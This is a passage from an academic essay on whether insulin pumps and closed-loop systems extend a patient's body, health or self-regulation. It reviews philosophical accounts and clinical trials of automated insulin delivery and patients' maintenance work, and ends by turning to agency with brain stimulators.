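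These conditions describe someone using a store of information, so they suit an insulin pump badly. A sleeping patient doesn't look up or accept anything from the pump, and muscle responds to insulin without any act of endorsement. Chalmers later added "sensorimotor interaction" to the definition, so that outside things belong to a mind because the person perceives and acts on them, which fits the pump even less well. A hybrid loop partly fits, because the user reads the screen and enters meals. A fully closed loop would fit less well, although it would behave more like a pancreas. The conditions therefore can't be the right test for bodily regulation, because a device can meet them less well by becoming more like an organ.

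According to White and colleagues, Chalmers added the sensorimotor requirement to pick out the cases that critics of the extended mind reject. These critics readily accept that a brain implant could become part of someone's mind, for example by restoring a lost ability to do arithmetic. Chalmers left implants out for that reason, so a device's lack of sensorimotor use is no evidence against counting it as an extension. White and colleagues say that both he and Clark now think the requirement too strong.

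### Extended allostatic control

White and colleagues are mainly interested in homes and classrooms full of sensors and software that learn about the people in them and act without waiting for instructions. They imagine a man called Utto, who works from home and suffers from stress. The system monitors his blood glucose to predict when his energy will dip and moves difficult tasks to better times. It slows his incoming email while he concentrates and uses light and vibration to calm him.

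Allostasis is regulation that anticipates need. White and colleagues link it to active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to keep future uncertainty low. Chronic stress damages the body by keeping it outside its usual range for too long. Utto's home helps him avoid this damage by predicting strain and reducing it, so White and colleagues call the home an extended allostatic control system.

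They also need a way to exclude other things that merely happen to help. Clark once considered whether rain on an office window, which can help a writer concentrate, was part of the writer's thinking. He decided it was not, because the writer's system had neither selected nor maintained the rain. In their view, Utto's lighting passes this test because it responds to his current state and serves his needs. What counts as part of him can also change from task to task, and they see no need for a fixed boundary.

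Much of this applies to an insulin system. The patient keeps it running because it controls glucose, and its output follows the patient's state every few minutes. A hybrid loop also fits the idea of a shifting boundary, because it depends on the patient at mealtimes but runs without them overnight. White and colleagues distinguish "palliative" extensions, which fill a gap, from "prosthetic" ones, which take over from an ability that still works. An insulin system is palliative when it compensates for lost beta cells and prosthetic when it does calculations the patient could still do by hand.

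The word "allostatic" fits less well because, in a hybrid loop, the patient still does much of the anticipating by announcing meals, and the device mainly extends the correction of errors. Utto's home, which is imaginary, has far more information about his day than an insulin system has about its user's.

White and colleagues also hold that allostatic control is cognitive, since it involves planning and acting to reduce uncertainty. They need this claim to show that Utto's *mind* extends into his home. A defender of medical devices can claim only that regulation extends, whether or not it is mental. But doing so gives up the best explanation of why the outside resource belongs to the person. In Clark's version of active inference, the brain recruits a tool the same way it recruits its own circuits, by estimating which will best reduce uncertainty. The patient recruits an insulin pump beforehand,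 by deciding to wear it, and no brain process recruits it during the night.

### Whether a broken pump is a disease

In *Health beyond biology*, Baretić and de Bruijn (2024) extend the idea from mind to health. Some people with diabetes use open-source automated insulin systems developed by the patient community. These systems have not gone through formal clinical evaluation, and doctors worry about liability if they support them. The paper responds with the "extended health hypothesis", a phrase that echoes a 2018 paper by the philosophers Nicolae Morar and Joshua August Skorburg. In Baretić and de Bruijn's version, a person's health includes any structure essential to their functioning, organic or not. For a child with type 1 diabetes, a sensor and pump would be part of the child's health.

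They conclude that if such devices are integral to health, using unregistered ones raises no ethical dilemma, but this does not follow. A kidney is integral to health, yet surgeons test donor kidneys before implanting them. If an insulin pump is part of a child, that is a reason to check its software more carefully.

In a companion article, *Technology beyond Biology; Isn't It Time to Update WHO's Definition of Health?*, Baretić, Primorac and colleagues (2024) propose adding "technological well-being" to the World Health Organization's definition, which refers to physical, mental and social well-being. They respond to the objection that this would overemphasise technology by arguing that technology improves health in all three respects. But that makes technology a means to the kinds of well-being already in the definition, which is a poor argument for adding a fourth.

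A less familiar WHO document, from 1984, can accommodate devices without any such addition. It describes health as the extent to which people can realise their aspirations, satisfy their needs, and change or cope with their environment (discussed in Menatti, Bich and Saborido, 2022, *Health and environment from adaptation to adaptivity*). By this description, a pump that helps someone do these things improves their health, whether or not it is part of them.

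Baretić and colleagues also ask whether a device fault should count as a disease. They note that ICD-11, the WHO's current classification of diseases, has codes for problems such as incompatibility between patient and device. But these are extension codes, which add detail to a diagnosis, so a doctor can use them to record that a device was involved without classifying the fault itself as a disease.

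*Ecosystem health and malfunctions* gives a more exact criterion, that an organism is in poor health when one of its parts malfunctions in a way that threatens its ability to maintain itself. Acute peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, meets this criterion, but mildly greasy, flaky skin does not. Suppose the tube of an insulin pump blocks in someone who has no beta cells. If the tube is part of the patient, the patient is ill as soon as it blocks, even while their glucose is still normal. If it is not, the blockage is more like running out of food, and the illness begins when the lack of insulin starts to harm the body.

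Whether a device's faults count as diseases may matter more for diagnosis than for treatment, since the patient replaces a faulty tube either way. In *Simulation-based research for digital health pathologies*, clinicians practised on simulated cases in which technology had caused the symptoms. They consistently reported ruling out organic causes first, and worried that they had no tests for technical ones. Breathing symptoms in someone with a vagus nerve stimulator, for instance, can mean that the device is malfunctioning. Doctors could learn to suspect the device sooner without calling its faults diseases.

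### Coupled to the body or part of it

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that the case for the extended mind rests on the fallacy of concluding that an object is part of someone's thinking because it is closely coupled to them. They joke that a pencil would then think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Similarly, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it.

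Adams and Aizawa argue that one needs a theory of what makes a process cognitive to show that something is part of a cognitive process. They suggest that cognition must involve content that does not come from social convention, as the meaning of the words in Otto's notebook does. In reply, *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) defends the extended mind and argues that Adams and Aizawa's account rules out extension only if implausible claims are added to it.

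The objection has less force against an insulin pump. The pump does not need content of any kind, because regulating glucose is not thinking. It is also fairly clear that a process is regulatory if it senses, compares and corrects. An insulin system does all three itself, whereas a pencil used for arithmetic does none of the calculating.

The nerve is not part of the muscle, but both are part of a reflex such as the knee jerk. Similarly, the pump is not part of the liver, but both plainly belong to one system that regulates glucose. Adams and Aizawa could accept that and still ask why the system should count as the patient's own regulation, which the example does not explain. It might equally be a larger system made up of a patient and a machine.

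The second premise, that the device does the same job, has a separate problem. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff argues that parity arguments either include too much or cannot settle how finely to describe the job. If the job is "lowering glucose when it is high", a walk after lunch does it too. But a description with enough detail about the pancreas rules out every pump on the market, which is the difficulty already raised about Sulmasy's "more or less".

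White and colleagues reply to the charge of fallacy by questioning the sharp distinction between causes and parts. The distinction is clear for a statue's marble, which makes up the statue without causing it, and for a fire alarm, which causes people to leave a building but isn't part of their leaving. It is harder to draw for processes that unfold over time. After a meal, each dose from an insulin system affects later glucose readings and is also a stage in bringing glucose back down, so it seems to be both cause and part. This reasonably answers the charge of fallacy but doesn't establish whose process it is.

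### Who keeps the pump going

One principled way to decide what belongs to an organism starts from the fact that organisms keep themselves in existence. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, compare them with a candle flame, whose heat vaporises the wax and draws in the oxygen that keep it burning. An organism also maintains the conditions for its own existence, but it does so through many distinct parts that depend on one another. Philosophers of biology call this mutual dependence organisational closure. For Mossio and colleagues, a part has a function if three conditions hold:

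1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. That organisation produces and maintains the part.
3. The system produces different parts that contribute in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. It keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the body builds and nourishes the heart. A flame fails the third condition, so nothing in it has a function. Oxygen and food help maintain the body, but the body does not make them, so Mossio and colleagues call them "useful" rather than functional.

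In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) ask whether adaptive behaviour and programmed autonomy could ever be enough for organisational closure, which they say people often mistake for feedback. A room thermostat, for example, closes a feedback loop but does nothing to maintain itself.

Bich and colleagues apply the idea to glucose and distinguish three levels of control. At the first, enzymes and transporters in the liver, muscle and fat process glucose directly. Insulin mostly works at the second, by changing what those enzymes and transporters do. At the third, regulators are regulated, as when insulin inhibits the cells that release glucagon. The regulating system also needs a part that responds to the body's state. In the beta cell, this part is a set of channels that close when more glucose gives the cell more energy, and their closing triggers the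 release of insulin.

An insulin system reproduces much of this arrangement. The sensor and algorithm take the place of the channels, and the insulin from the pump acts on the same transporters as insulin from the pancreas. But a factory produces the pump, and the patient's body can neither renew nor repair it. *Regulation in ecological systems* lists five criteria that Bich and colleagues set for biological regulation, and the first is that the living system must produce the regulator. On a strict reading, then, the pump is useful in the way that oxygen is, however much the patient depends on it. Mossio and colleagues left artefacts for later work, so this conclusion comes from applying their conditions and is not their own.

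The strict reading is also hard to apply to some natural parts of the body. The table separates building a part from maintaining it.

| Case | Does the patient's body build it? | Does the patient's body keep it in working order? |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Yes | Yes |
| Tooth enamel | Yes | Hardly, since it cannot grow back |
| Kidney from an identical twin | No | Yes |
| Gut bacteria | No, they reproduce themselves | Partly, by housing and feeding them |
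| Insulin pump | No | Only through what the patient deliberately does |

A part can come from elsewhere, as a transplanted kidney does, if the body then sustains it. A part the body built, such as tooth enamel, can still belong to the body even if the body cannot renew it. The body did not build the pump, and it sustains the pump only if the patient's deliberate actions count as the organism's own maintenance.

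Defenders of extension can point to gut bacteria, which are separate organisms that the body did not make. They help with digestion, and many biologists treat them as part of a larger unit that includes their host. This weakens any rule that the parts of an organism must share its origin. It gives less support to the claim that the pump extends the body, because the bacteria reproduce inside the body, feeding on what the host eats, and a pump cannot reproduce.

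Another reply draws a comparison with diet. People cannot make vitamin C and have to eat it, but nobody thinks this makes their metabolism any less their own. A regulatory system can therefore be the body's own even if it needs outside supplies. This is a good answer to the objection that a pump needs refilling with insulin. It does not cover the pump itself, because the body builds its own parts from food, while the pump arrives ready-made.

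Social care provides a stronger reply. Infants cannot feed themselves or keep warm for long, and many adults need someone to wash, feed or turn them, yet they are all still living organisms that regulate themselves. Menatti and colleagues include creating supportive environments in their account of health, with community-centred care as one example. *Enactive and simondonian reflections on mental disorders* distinguishes adaptation, in which an organism adjusts to changes around it, from adaptivity, in which it anticipates trouble and changes its relation to its surroundings in advance. A patient who orders sensors, charges a controller and fits a new pump every three days is showing adaptivity.

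Mossio and colleagues themselves suggest that the sound of a heartbeat could have a secondary function, because it lets a doctor diagnose disease and so helps to keep the heart going. If a benefit that depends on a doctor's actions counts, one that depends on the patient's own actions might count too. The pump keeps alive the patient who maintains it, so together they satisfy the maintenance half of the second condition.

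A factory still has to produce the pump. One could enlarge the system to include the manufacturer, the clinic and whoever pays, as Mossio and colleagues do when they place the function of reproductive organs in a larger system of many organisms. The pump would then have a function within a network of people and institutions, but calling what that network does the patient's *self*-regulation would stretch the term a long way.

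The organisational account therefore supports a limited form of extension. An insulin pump does not belong to the body's involuntary regulation, because no involuntary process builds or sustains it. It more plausibly belongs to the patient's own management of diabetes, which was already a feedback loop of deliberate acts and manufactured items such as syringes and test strips. This depends on what the patient does. A deeply sedated patient on a ventilator does nothing to maintain it. Staff maintain it, so it is part of their care for the patient rather than the patient's own management.

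### Whose norm the loop serves

According to Bich and colleagues, organisms and machines also differ in why they hold a variable steady. A machine does so because its designer wanted that, while an organism does so to stay alive and may let the variable change when that works better. During an infection, for example, the body raises its target temperature, and the person shivers until they reach it.

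According to *Empowerment*, the French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem held that living things are never indifferent to their surroundings. When something threatens them, they impose new norms on themselves or on the environment. Canguilhem based his view of health on this ability. He thought a healthy organism can go beyond the norm that currently defines what is normal. A sick organism also has a norm, but it is a narrow one that the organism cannot change when circumstances do.

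By this standard, a loop that held glucose at 110 mg/dL in all circumstances would resemble illness more than health. Before a long run, a higher target lowers the risk of hypoglycaemia. In pregnancy, doctors aim for lower glucose than usual. Current insulin systems can adapt their estimate of how much insulin the person needs, but they don't change the target, which someone sets within the manufacturer's limits.

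A target set from outside does not by itself rule out self-regulation. Nobody chooses their natural glucose range, and most biologists would say evolution set it. But a pump is not bound by its target in the way the body is bound by its norms. Mossio and colleagues argue that an organism's activity supplies its own norm, because the organism ceases to exist if that activity fails. A pump would hold glucose at a harmful target just as steadily, without any harm to itself. The reason for preferring 110 to 200 has to come from the patient, or from someone acting for them.

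A patient who raises the target before a run sets a new norm, and the pump puts it into effect. This is close to what Canguilhem meant by health, although it works through a decision rather than a reflex. If only the clinic can change the target, the loop mainly carries out the clinic's norm. That may still be good treatment, and a patient who understands and agrees with the target may regard it as their own, but the patient cannot change it to suit a new situation.

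*From the harmony to the tension* describes the neurologist Kurt Goldstein's view that a damaged organism restores order by living within a smaller range of activities and surroundings, and that recovery gives it a new norm instead of bringing back the old one. This suggests judging a device by the range of situations in which it lets the patient live, as well as by how well it controls the variable it regulates. An insulin system that lets someone sleep through the night widens that range compared with injections, even though the person has to carry supplies they didn't need before diabetes. A ventilator can keep carbon dioxide normal while the patient's range is still limited to one room.

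Clynes and Kline thought that no automatic controller could fully deal with a psychotic episode during a long voyage, and that the astronaut might deny being ill and refuse medication. They therefore wanted a crewmate, or someone on earth, to be able to release the drug by remote control. The capsule would be the same kind as in the blood pressure loop, but it would no longer extend the astronaut's self-regulation, because other people would decide when the astronaut's mind had strayed too far from normal and would correct it over the astronaut's objection.

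## What automation takes over from the patient

In established type 1 diabetes, an insulin loop mainly takes over the patient's deliberate work, which Wiedemann calls "doing pancreas" (*Being on standby*, 2021). Eva, a participant in this ethnographic study, pricked her finger in a café, put a drop of blood on a test strip, read the number, set a dose on her insulin pen and injected it into her abdomen. People who manage diabetes this way do this before they eat, exercise, drive or sleep, after they eat, and whenever they feel unwell. According to *Transformations in Diabetes Care*, patients make dozens of treatment decisions a day, each with a risk of taking too much insulin, which can kill.

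Estimating the carbohydrate in a meal is harder than measuring glucose. *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a Canadian trial in which 10- to 17-year-olds misjudged carbohydrate by an average of 32%, or about 19 grams for a meal containing 60 grams. If someone takes one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, and each unit lowers their glucose by 40 mg/dL, that error would leave their glucose nearly 80 mg/dL too high or too low.

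The patient's work continues at night. Before she had a closed loop, Olivia, another of Wiedemann's interviewees, woke to her sensor's alarms and had to eat sugar. On other nights her glucose rose while she slept, and the symptoms lasted into the next day.

Much of the work that automation takes over is only about forty years old, and earlier devices created some of it. For decades, patients tested their urine, compared the result with a colour chart and ate fixed meals at fixed times. In the 1980s, portable meters and then faster insulins let them eat when they liked, but meant they had to count carbohydrates and match a dose to every meal.

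### What each kind of system leaves to the user

The table follows Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, who sort insulin systems by what the user still has to manage.

| System | What it does automatically | What the user still manages |
|---|---|---|
| Pump with a glucose sensor | Shows glucose, delivers a programmed background dose | Lows, highs, meals, exercise, faults |
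| Pump that suspends for low glucose | Also stops insulin when it predicts a low | Highs, meals, exercise, faults |
| Hybrid closed loop | Also gives more insulin for highs | Meals, exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity, faults |
| Loop without meal announcements | Also covers meals | Exercise, changes in insulin sensitivity, faults |
| Loop without any announcements | Also handles exercise, stress and illness | Faults |

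Researchers disagree about what counts as "fully closed". Many use the term for any loop that needs no meal announcements, even if the user still has to prepare for exercise. Some reserve it for a system that the user can ignore for days. In all of these systems, the user still has to deal with equipment faults.

Users of hybrid loops do not always keep taking the meal doses that the system leaves to them. *Insulin Bolus Patterns in Newly Diagnosed Youth With Type 1 Diabetes* describes young people who at first took about 5.5 meal doses a day. Over 48 months, they came to take one or two fewer a day, and their time in range fell. Skipped doses probably contributed, but the insulin they took per 10 grams of carbohydrate also rose by half, which suggests that their needs had changed and their settings had not been adjusted enough to match.

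### Doing without meal announcements

In October 2026, researchers published the first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, a successor to the algorithm in the MiniMed 780G. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults with type 1 diabetes used it for three consecutive three-week phases. Their average time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 76.7% when they could announce meals at will, and 73.8% when they announced none.

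Without announcements, patients therefore spent about two hours less per day in range, and announcing at will recovered about a third of that time. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 0.2% to 0.3% of the time in every phase, so it was probably high for most of the lost time.

The participants had managed their diabetes well beforehand, spending about 83% of their time in range on the 780G. Vivera did no better when they announced their meals, so any advantage lies in how well it works when they don't. The trial did not establish how much burden each phase relieved, so it is unclear what benefit users got for the two hours.

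The loss was smaller in CLOSE-IT, a randomised trial whose preliminary results Lal and colleagues describe. Adults used an open-source system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, then either stopped or continued announcing meals for another 12. Time in range at the end was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. In a smaller trial at a residential camp, 16 adolescents spent between 80% and 83% of their time in range whether they counted carbohydrates, gave a rough meal size or announced nothing. They used each approach for only three days.

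These comparisons are loose because the algorithms differ, but the Vivera participants may also have lost more because they were so good at announcing meals. People who announce meals less reliably have less to lose. Kadiyala, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, interviewed 12 of the 24 participants in a trial for teenagers with persistently high glucose. A loop that needed no announcements kept the trial's participants in range 45% of the time, against 32% with their usual pump and a sensor. One 14-year-old admitted that she used to "sneak food" without taking insulin for it, so the loop was partly doing work that nobody had been doing.

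*Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) reports on FCL@Home, a trial of another such loop in people aged 14 to 60. The trial compared the loop with each person's usual treatment, either a hybrid loop or a pump and sensor without automation. Participants spent five days under supervision, then used the system at home for a week. According to *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?*, a summary from the Canadian diabetes registry BETTER, nobody had to give a manual dose, and time in range rose by 6 percentage points overall and by about 13 points in those who had started with the highest long-term glucose.

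Most of the improvement came at night, when nobody announces meals, and some of the comparison treatments involved no automation. The trial is therefore better evidence for automation in general than for dropping meal announcements. Participants still had to stop 16 times during 82 supervised exercise sessions to treat glucose below 70 mg/dL, though it never fell below 54. They also reported some decreases in quality of life, control and flexibility, despite better glucose levels.

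### Who chooses the target

Vivera accepts a target as low as 90 mg/dL. Most of the participants nevertheless kept it at 100, and a few chose something higher.

Participants may have stayed with a familiar number, since they had come from the 780G, whose lowest target is 100, and clinics often start people at that setting. In *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients*, for example, the researchers set everyone's 780G to 100 at first. Participants may also have decided that a lower target wasn't worth the risk, because it leaves less room before glucose becomes too low, and people who are already in range 83% of the time have little to gain.

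The manufacturer sets the limits, a clinician often enters the first value, and the user can change it. Leaving the default in place is a weak way of setting a goal, but these users still had a choice, because they could have set a lower value.

The glucose target also reflects only part of what users want. In the first phase, participants announced every meal and spent 82% of their time in range. In the last phase, they used the same algorithm but could choose whether to announce meals, and their time in range was 77%. They accepted over an hour less in range each day in exchange for fewer interruptions at meals, a preference that no glucose target can reflect.

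Some systems let users adjust the treatment without changing the target. CamAPS HX, the fully closed loop in Kadiyala and colleagues' study, has an optional "Boost" function that makes the algorithm deliver insulin more intensively for a while and an optional "Ease-off" function that does the opposite. The teenagers typically used Boost two or three times a week, for instance after sugary food, and some used Ease-off before sport. They no longer had to announce anything to the system, but they still intervened when they had information that the algorithm lacked.

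### A standard for fully closed loops

Brynn Marks and colleagues published a roadmap in October 2026 that sets out what a fully closed loop must achieve. (She is not the Marks who reviewed closed-loop neuromodulation.) They wrote it for Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes research charity that issued its first such roadmap in 2009. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, explains that the roadmap specifies results and leaves the choice of technology to developers, who may use a second hormone, extra sensors, AI or an additional drug.

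Every system must work without requiring the patient to announce meals or activity, and must limit time with glucose below 54 mg/dL to less than 1%. The classes depend on time in tight range (70 to 140 mg/dL), which recent evidence links more closely to damage to small blood vessels than time in the usual range.

| Class | Time in tight range | Further requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 50%, roughly equal to 70% in the usual range | None |
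| 2 | Over 70% | None |
| 1 | Over 90% | None |
| 1a | Over 90% | No glucose below 54 mg/dL in a 30-minute test of moderate exercise |

The exercise test is fairly lenient. It starts with glucose in tight range and at least two hours after any carbohydrate, so that little insulin from a recent meal is still active. In FCL@Home, no participant's glucose fell below 54 mg/dL during the exercise sessions, but about one in five sessions ended with the participant having to stop and take sugar.

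The roadmap gives equal weight to what users report about their own lives. Trials must include a representative range of people. Participants who start with high distress or poor quality of life must improve meaningfully, and those who start with good scores must not get worse. These requirements are meant to stop developers from proving a system only on very committed users who eat little carbohydrate.

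A system must meet each of these requirements separately, so excellent glucose control cannot make up for a worse quality of life. Vivera's 73.8% without announcements is a little above the rough equivalent of Class 3, but a system cannot qualify until a trial has measured how its users feel. Losses of control and flexibility like those reported in FCL@Home could disqualify a system with good glucose figures.

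### How user and algorithm adapt to each other

A hybrid loop works best when the user can anticipate what the algorithm will do. In *Listening to Women*, a study of closed loops in pregnancy, one woman said she held off giving herself a correction when she saw the pump increasing her background insulin. She avoided the double correction that causes swings in the toy model.

Many users' time in range improves when they start using a loop and then levels off at 70% to 75%. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia suspect this happens because people don't adjust to how the system behaves. They tested a remedy in a randomised trial, *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (2025), which 72 adults completed.

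The University of Virginia's *Interactive Artificial Pancreas Better Controls Type 1 Diabetes Using Digital Twins* (2025) describes software that re-optimised the settings of each person's insulin system every two weeks to suit their recent data. Each person also had a "digital twin", a computer simulation fitted to their own metabolism. A user who wondered whether to raise the background insulin overnight could try the change on the twin, see what would have happened to their glucose, and learn how the algorithm would respond before changing the real pump.

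One group started with the loop alone and added the new tools in stages, while the other started with all the tools and dropped them in stages. Wu and colleagues report the average time in range for each phase.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding tools (38 people) | Loop alone: 72.3% | Intermediate stage: 72.5% | All tools: 76.8% |
| Removing tools (34 people) | All tools: 77.9% | Intermediate stage: 77.9% | Loop alone: 78.0% |

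In the first phase, the group with all the tools did nearly six points better than the group with the loop alone. The group that started with the tools also lost nothing when they were removed. This is a switch-off test of the tools, though not of the loop, and it suggests that something lasting had changed. Users may have learned how their pumps behaved. But the software had also tuned the pumps, and if those settings stayed in place, they alone may have maintained the improvement. This group also had no phase before the tools were introduced, so its members may simply have had better control from the start.

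Kovatchev calls this arrangement "human–machine co-regulation". The UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn’t Automation* (2026) summarises a March 2026 lecture in which he argued that co-regulation suits diabetes management because the decisions never stop. Participants logged in to the system about once a day, so part of the gain came from new work on their part.

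An algorithm that learns can also restrict its user. If it adjusts meal doses to how someone usually announces food, that person has to keep announcing it the same way. Lal and colleagues point out that the open-source systems they studied do not adapt to announcements, so users can count carbohydrates at breakfast, give a rough estimate at lunch and announce nothing at dinner.

People may also distrust what an algorithm has learned. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of a calculator that adapted its dose suggestions to people who injected their insulin. They accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control was no better. A closed loop gives most of its doses automatically, so the user has no such chance to refuse them.

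### The work of keeping the loop running

Olivia's nights had been very disturbed, but she slept through them once she had a closed loop. She also has to maintain the system. Every third day she refills the pump and attaches it to a fresh patch of skin. She replaces the sensor after 10 days and its transmitter after three months, and every evening she charges her phone, her watch and a small radio device that links the phone to the pump. She carries a power bank, spare batteries, emergency syringes and an ordinary glucose meter in case something fails.

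Wiedemann compares this to being on call. Most days nothing goes wrong, but the user has to be ready for a bent tube, a lost connection or a crashed app and, unlike a worker on call, has no colleague to take over. Tomas, another interviewee, preferred the old technology in one respect, because "with a pen, nothing can go wrong". He also found the alarms tiring, although he was glad to have them.

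Hansen and Langstrup (2024), in *I spend more time on the ecosystem than on the disease*, found much the same among three Danish users. They interviewed each user three times and asked them to keep photo diaries. Hannah takes her phone and radio transmitter to the shower so that the pump stays connected. When salt water got into one of her devices, she stopped using the loop while she tried to get a newer sensor from her clinic. Jesper, whose words became the paper's title, runs through "mental checklists" whenever he leaves home. He still sees an advantage in looking after electronics instead of a disease, because everyone charges a phone and checking one doesn't attract stares.

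The two studies cover only five users, all of whom had built their own systems, which can involve more devices than commercial ones. Wiedemann's description of life with a loop rests mainly on two users. Hansen and Langstrup expect that users of commercial systems would do less maintenance but might have other complaints, such as irrelevant alarms and settings they cannot change.

Commercial and fully closed systems still need maintenance. The teenagers in Kadiyala and colleagues' study complained that they had to keep replacing the pump's small insulin cartridge. *Bihormonal fully closed-loop glucose control in adolescents with Type 1 diabetes* describes a trial of a system that delivers two hormones. The trial excluded anyone unwilling to respond to the system's alarms or living alone at night. No one in the trial had to control the hormone doses, but someone had to supervise the system,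 and a second person had to be in the home at night.

This upkeep is also the best reason to count the pump as part of the patient's own management. If a manufacturer or clinic took over all the maintenance, patients would have less to do, but there would be less reason to count the pump this way.

### People who build their own systems

Some patients built closed-loop systems years before they could buy them. They connected existing sensors and pumps to algorithms that they wrote and shared online under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting. By March 2024, at least 3,262 people had reported using such systems, according to *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, and the real number is probably higher.

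Delay was only one of their reasons. *Patient‐led innovation and global health justice* (Jansky, Hendl and Nocanda, 2024) describes frustration with companies that did not provide the tools people needed, give them access to their data or explain what happened to it. It quotes Dana Lewis, a founder of the open-source project OpenAPS, who felt that manufacturers saw her as "just" the patient, with no option to change a device that did not meet her needs. Wiedemann adds that many patients found the early commercial systems too hard to customise.

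These users wanted more control, and they gained it by setting the rules for a machine that they built to make most of the dosing decisions. Sofia, in Hansen and Langstrup's study, lets her system calculate doses because, as she says, it is a computer and she is not. When the interviewers asked whether she and the system were collaborating, she said "dominatrix" would be a better word. She chose its settings, monitors it and sometimes overrules it.

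Her control is limited because the open-source system offers more options than she can easily test. She first tried changing the settings to reduce insulin on long hikes, but finding the right reduction would have meant testing 40%, 50% and 60% on separate trips. She now switches the pump off for about the first two hours. She feels safest with this option, the simplest one, because she knows exactly what is happening.

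Control over the rules also let users explore what the systems could do. OpenAPS developers added a feature that gives frequent small doses while reducing the background rate, so that insulin acts sooner, and another that responds to rising glucose even if the user hasn't announced a meal. Some users then adjusted their settings and stopped announcing meals altogether. In January 2026, Lal and colleagues wrote that systems based on the OpenAPS algorithm were still the only ones outside trials that offered use without meal announcements.

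These systems are demanding to set up. Tomas, who learned to program when he was young, said one has to take a holiday to do it. Lal and colleagues consider a well-configured system simpler to operate than most commercial ones, but configuring one takes knowledge and time that many patients don't have.

### Relief, lost skills and attention to the body

All 12 users interviewed in Kadiyala and colleagues' study said that managing diabetes took less effort, and some slept better or went out more. One teenager told his friends that he was "not really diabetic at the moment", and another screamed to her mother that she no longer had to count carbohydrates.

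The questionnaire results were less clear. After eight weeks, the average score for diabetes distress was 63 on the loop and 72 with usual treatment, and the average for fear of low glucose was 56 and 60, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was small, and the questionnaires cover many sources of distress that a pump does not affect, so these results are only weak evidence against the relief that users describe. *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology* (2026), a joint statement by the European and American diabetes associations, concludes that automated systems often improve quality of life without fully removing distress.

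This relief may come with a loss of skill. The clearest sign comes from the same teenagers, who needed between a few days and two weeks to readjust when they went back to their old pumps. Their glucose was often erratic during this time because they forgot to take insulin for meals. They had lost a habit, at least briefly, though they may still have known how to calculate a dose. Kadiyala and colleagues relied on interviews and did not test the skill itself.

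A skill can also fade without automation. In the Canadian trial, half of the young people used an AI tool to help them assess meals. In the group without the tool, the average error in counting carbohydrates rose from 32% to 38% over three months. The group with the tool had an average error of 27% at the end, but it is unclear how well they would have counted without it. To measure how a closed loop affects this skill, researchers would need to ask long-term users and comparable people without a loop to estimate meals and work out doses unaided.

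Loops may also change how people pay attention to their bodies. Before continuous sensors, patients had to notice shaking or sweating and decide whether to test. Wiedemann observes that loop users need to be less alert to these signs, because the algorithm prevents many lows and an alarm sounds for the rest. But her interviews cannot measure how much less attention users pay, and she warns against exaggerating the shift from caring for the body to caring for devices. Users who pay less attention to symptoms may still be able to feel them, and the clamp studies of hypoglycaemia awareness found no sign that closed loops worsen this ability.

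Automation might also change eating habits. Some of the teenagers ate more unhealthy food because they expected the loop to deal with it, while others became more careful because the loop responded slowly to high glucose. In CLOSE-IT, people who stopped announcing meals ate about as much carbohydrate as those who continued.

Losing a skill matters less if the patient never needs it again. The two diabetes associations accept that people would need to understand less with automation, but only if the technology always worked, which it does not. Someone who never properly learned to test for ketones, the acids that build up when the body runs short of insulin, may do too little when a pump stops delivering.

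## Agency when the device acts on the brain

A brain stimulator may change what its user wants to do, and not only what they have to do, as an insulin system does, because it acts on the organ with which people feel, decide and move. This worry is older than closed loops. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) quotes some people with Parkinson's disease who had conventional stimulators and told researchers that they felt "like a robot" or "like an electric doll". A closed loop adds further uncertainty because the stimulation changes automatically and the person may not know when.

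### Acting, feeling that one acts and governing oneself

Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) summarise the standard philosophical account of action in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*. On this account, a movement is an action if the person's own mental states, such as a belief and an intention, cause it in the right way. Waving to a friend is an action and a tremor is not. The words "in the right way" exclude movements that an intention causes by accident. If someone intends to pull a trigger, and the intention frightens them so much that their finger jerks, they have not acted.

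The sense of agency is the feeling of doing something oneself. It usually accompanies agency, but one can increase while the other decreases. Tesink and colleagues give the example of a woman with Parkinson's disease whose implant increases her agency by helping her move better, but who feels alienated from the device, which reduces her sense of agency.

Autonomy is the capacity to govern oneself by values one accepts. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (Lavazza, 2018) uses the philosopher John Christman's definition, in which an autonomous person lives by reasons and motives that they take as their own and that do not come from manipulation. Someone can therefore act without autonomy. For example, a good person brainwashed into doing wrong still acts on beliefs and intentions, but most people would not call that person self-governing.

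The table shows how a closed loop for a movement disorder could affect each of these while leaving the others alone.

| What happens | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The loop suppresses a tremor, so the patient can pour tea again | Agency improves | She felt that her movements were hers before, and she still chooses her treatment |
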